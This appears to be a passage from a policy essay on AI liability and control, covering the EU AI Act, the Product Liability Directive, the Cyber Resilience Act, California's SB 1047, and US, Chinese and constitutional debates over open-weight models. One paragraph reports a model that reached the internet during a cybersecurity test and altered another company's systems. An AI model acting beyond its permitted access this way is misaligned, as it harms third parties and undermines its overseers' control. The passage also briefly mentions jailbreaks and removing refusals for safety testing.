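The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have additional duties to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open-source models too. A developer that plans to make the weights public has to do most of this work before release.

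The new ban on non-consensual sexual images ties duties more explicitly to control. A provider may not market a system that foreseeably produces such images without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The European Union explains in the preamble to the 2026 amendments that a provider with effective control, for instance through a website, could track misuse. Corrections need only be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, with open-source release given as an example in the preamble. A company that hosts an image generator would probably have to retrain its filter, while one that published the weights might only have to post a better version.

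Responsibility can also pass to another company. A business that turns a general system into a high-risk one replaces the original provider as the provider of that system. The original provider must still hand over documentation, warn of known faults and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of supply could therefore remove the duty to help.

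### Control under the Product Liability Directive

A separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets out who compensates an injured person. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. People can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that they don't use only for work. They can also claim for lost or corrupted data, unless they use the data for work at all. They must prove that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

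Offering AI by subscription does not exempt a developer from liability either. In the preamble, the European Union states that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that AI developers are manufacturers. It excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product, but does not say whether a file of model weights alone is software or information.

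Much then depends on "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer controls a product if it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. It also controls a component or modification that it supplies, makes or approves.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect lies in software within its control, or in the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer may also argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but only if that remained true for as long as it had control. Member states may abolish this second defence.

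The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably exempts a university that publishes a model for research, but generally not a company that charges for a model or supplies it in return for personal data. The law is less settled for companies that publish weights for free and hope to profit in other ways, as Alibaba may by attracting customers to its cloud business. Such a release may well be covered, because the directive applies to commercial supply even when it is free of charge, but no court has yet ruled on this.

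### One fault in a hosted, a sold and a published model

In this hypothetical case, a company sold the household robot from the earlier example in Europe in 2027. The robot recommended mixing two cleaning products, and the fumes put its owner in hospital. In the first two columns of the table, one company makes both the robot and the model.

| When the advice became dangerous | Hosted model | Model sold in an unconnected robot | Published model in another company's robot |
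|---|---|---|---|
| It was dangerous from the start | Company liable | Company liable | Robot maker liable, and the developer too if its release was commercial |
| An update introduced it | Company liable | Does not arise without updates | Robot maker liable if it supplied or approved the update |
| A new cleaning product, launched in 2029, reacts with an old one | Company liable if safety required an update | Company has a good defence | Robot maker liable if it could have updated the robot; developer's position unclear |

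In the first row, selling the robot outright does not help the company avoid liability. The weights in an unconnected robot never change, so the company can hardly argue that the fault appeared after the sale.

Control makes the difference in the third row. The company that hosts its model could have added a warning about the new product. The company that sold an unconnected robot can reply that the robot's advice was safe in 2027, when the robot left its control. This defence could fail if the company posts memory cards with new software to owners, because it could then still supply updates.

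The developer of the published model cannot install anything on the robot, but it can post a corrected file at any time, and the directive refers to the ability to *supply* updates. A court might accept that as control. It might also decide that control requires being able to reach the product, which would release the developer from the day it published the model.

If the robot maker had fine-tuned the model in a way that created a new hazard, it would count as the manufacturer of the altered version. If the owner had ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, a court could reduce or refuse the owner's compensation, but a visitor who breathed the same fumes could normally still claim in full. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer to ask about drains has no robot maker to sue, so they can claim only from the developer. If the developer is a university,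 they may have no claim against anyone under this law.

The directive does much less about deliberate misuse. A business that loses money in a cyberattack cannot claim under it. An injured person could, but would first have to show that the model is defective because it helps criminals. If they showed this, the criminal's part in the harm would not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

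The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for missing updates but does not require them to issue any. Prighter's *Recital 31* explains that this duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The duty covers security flaws in software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix these flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time.

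In this case the law requires the manufacturer to have control. The Act's annex, as published by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to design products so that updates can fix security flaws. Where suitable, updates install automatically by default, but users can opt out or postpone them. Owners can therefore still refuse updates, as supporters of ownership would want, but a manufacturer may not sell a connected robot it cannot patch.

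Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The Act also covers remote servers that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed the software for them or was responsible for it. It generally does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

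Open-source stewards, such as foundations that maintain free software for commercial use, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited flaws in projects they help develop, but authorities cannot fine them. Companies that build free software into their products have heavier duties. According to the text on SpringLex, they must check that each component does not weaken the product's security, even if a volunteer wrote it.

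None of this would have required anyone to correct the robot's advice about cleaning products, because bad advice is not a security flaw. It is less clear how the Act treats a jailbreak that lets an outsider take over a robot by talking to it.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to combine both kinds of duty in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down promptly and completely. The definition of a full shutdown covered only training and the copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off copies of Llama on other people's machines.

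The developer also had to take reasonable care that the model, and versions that others derived from it, did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. The developer remained responsible for a derived version unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on extensive fine-tuning.

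Supporters argued that a company able to spend $100 million on training could afford to test for catastrophe, and that the largest developers had already promised to do so. Critics replied that nobody can foresee what strangers will do with published weights, so a cautious developer would stop publishing them. The text supports both readings. It required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, but it left courts to decide what care a publisher owes when it cannot correct its mistakes.

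California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but imposes no shutdown duty.

### Review before release, export controls and bans

The American debate moved to the federal government in 2026. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out those with open weights. It attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a start-up group, the Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models.

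MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but wants the review to include them. He points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. An outside tester's mistake let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense for that decision to excuse the successor from the tests that a closed model needs.

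Opponents say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because a developer that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the job and refuse it. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the refusals themselves and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

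MacCarthy would also ban dangerous models that fail their review, whether open or closed. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American users because "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy responds that American law can reach model-hosting sites and cloud companies, and that governments ban guns even though some criminals keep them. Enforcing a ban through these sites and companies would have some effect on the largest models. The gun comparison is less convincing, because models, unlike guns, can be copied for free. A ban would do little about small models or about clouds in other countries. MacCarthy hopes to close this gap through cooperation with China.

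A narrower proposal would ban only Chinese models. American companies that build on them would lose cheap and adaptable tools, and a dangerous American model would remain legal. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), MacCarthy would instead require safety tests of every model, whatever its origin. People who worry about dependence on China would object that safety tests do not measure it.

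Export controls are the instrument the government has actually used. In June it ordered a licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the requirement within three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. A defender of the order could point out that Anthropic trained a better classifier before the government lifted the requirement.

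Export controls fit published weights less well, because American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and large data centres are obvious candidates.

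### First Amendment limits

An American law that required permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a licence to speak. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas.

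Researchers publish, study and build on weights as they do with code, but nobody can read an idea from a list of billions of numbers, and most people download weights to make a machine do something. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

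*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what these protections might be. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to forbid a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. Under similar rules for model weights, an agency might have 30 days to review a model, after which the developer could publish the weights unless the agency had asked a judge to stop it. Supporters of restriction could object that 30 days is too short to find a subtle danger and that a judge may be poorly qualified to assess one. But a court might strike down a law without such protections, which would leave no review at all.

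### China's position

China's government supports both open models and control over AI, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that it has not yet decided how to balance the two. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster points out that the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 plan, that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that he ended the speech by calling for better protection against loss of control. The tiered rules and draft export controls that followed between August and October fit Webster's reading.

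Openness benefits China in several ways. Chinese models have entered products around the world, which may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also undercut American developers' prices. And because Chinese developers are short of chips, they benefit when other people run the models on their own machines.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will end open releases. The largest models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens would have to go through platforms that verify identities and monitor messages. China already has detailed rules for companies that host AI services for the public, so it does not need to recall weights to keep control at home. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change the policy. The state could stop its companies from publishing,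 so he infers that officials judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

### Escaping liability by giving up control

If a developer is liable only for what it controls, it can reduce its liability by giving control up. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 robots. Without updates, dangers that emerge after the sale would injure 50 people a year, at a cost of €40,000 per injury. Updates costing €1 million a year would prevent 45 of those injuries.

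| | Cost of updates | Cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company keeps sending updates | €1 million | €0.2 million | €1.2 million |
| Company ends updates | None | €2 million | €2 million |

Society is better off if the company keeps sending updates. But if the company is liable only while it can send them, it pays €1.2 million if it continues and nothing if it stops, in which case the injured people bear the €2 million cost of their injuries. If the company had to pay for the injuries in either case, it would keep sending updates.

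EU law limits how far a developer can avoid liability by giving up control. The developer remains liable for defects that existed when it released the product, and most of a published model's dangerous behaviour is already in the weights at that point. The Cyber Resilience Act stops makers of connected products from ending security updates early. A court could also find that a robot that cannot be corrected is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Developers also have a commercial reason not to publish their weights to avoid liability, since they would lose much of their subscription income.

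A gap remains for faults that nobody could have discovered at release. If researchers find a new kind of fault two years later, a developer that still hosts its model can no longer claim that the fault is undiscoverable. A developer that published the weights can argue that its control ended on the day of release, when nobody could have found the fault. It therefore has less reason to keep looking for faults, even though the published copies are harder to correct.

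Legislators could close the gap by imposing more duties at release, as SB 1047 tried to. A developer might have to test a model with its refusals removed, publish the results, and keep a list of firms that want safety notices. It can do all of this without access to anyone's copy. The objection is that such duties burden small developers and universities most, which is why the EU has a non-commercial exemption. Applying the duties only to models above a certain level of ability would spare most of them.

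Other duties can fall on whoever has control after release. The Product Liability Directive already places them on a robot maker that builds a free model into its product. From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and, if a system appears dangerous, to suspend it and tell its provider. A cloud company that serves a published model could have similar duties, since it can patch or withdraw its own copy. But a small firm that builds on a free model may be unable to find faults that the model's developer missed, and if the firm goes bankrupt, its customers may get no compensation.

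Compulsory insurance would help in that case, because the insurer would still pay. An insurer could also charge more for a product that nobody can correct, so the company in the example would bear part of the cost of ending updates. But the insurer would have little past data for setting the price, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. The directive does not require insurance. The Commission must review the directive by 9 December 2030 and report on whether manufacturers have been able to get liability insurance.
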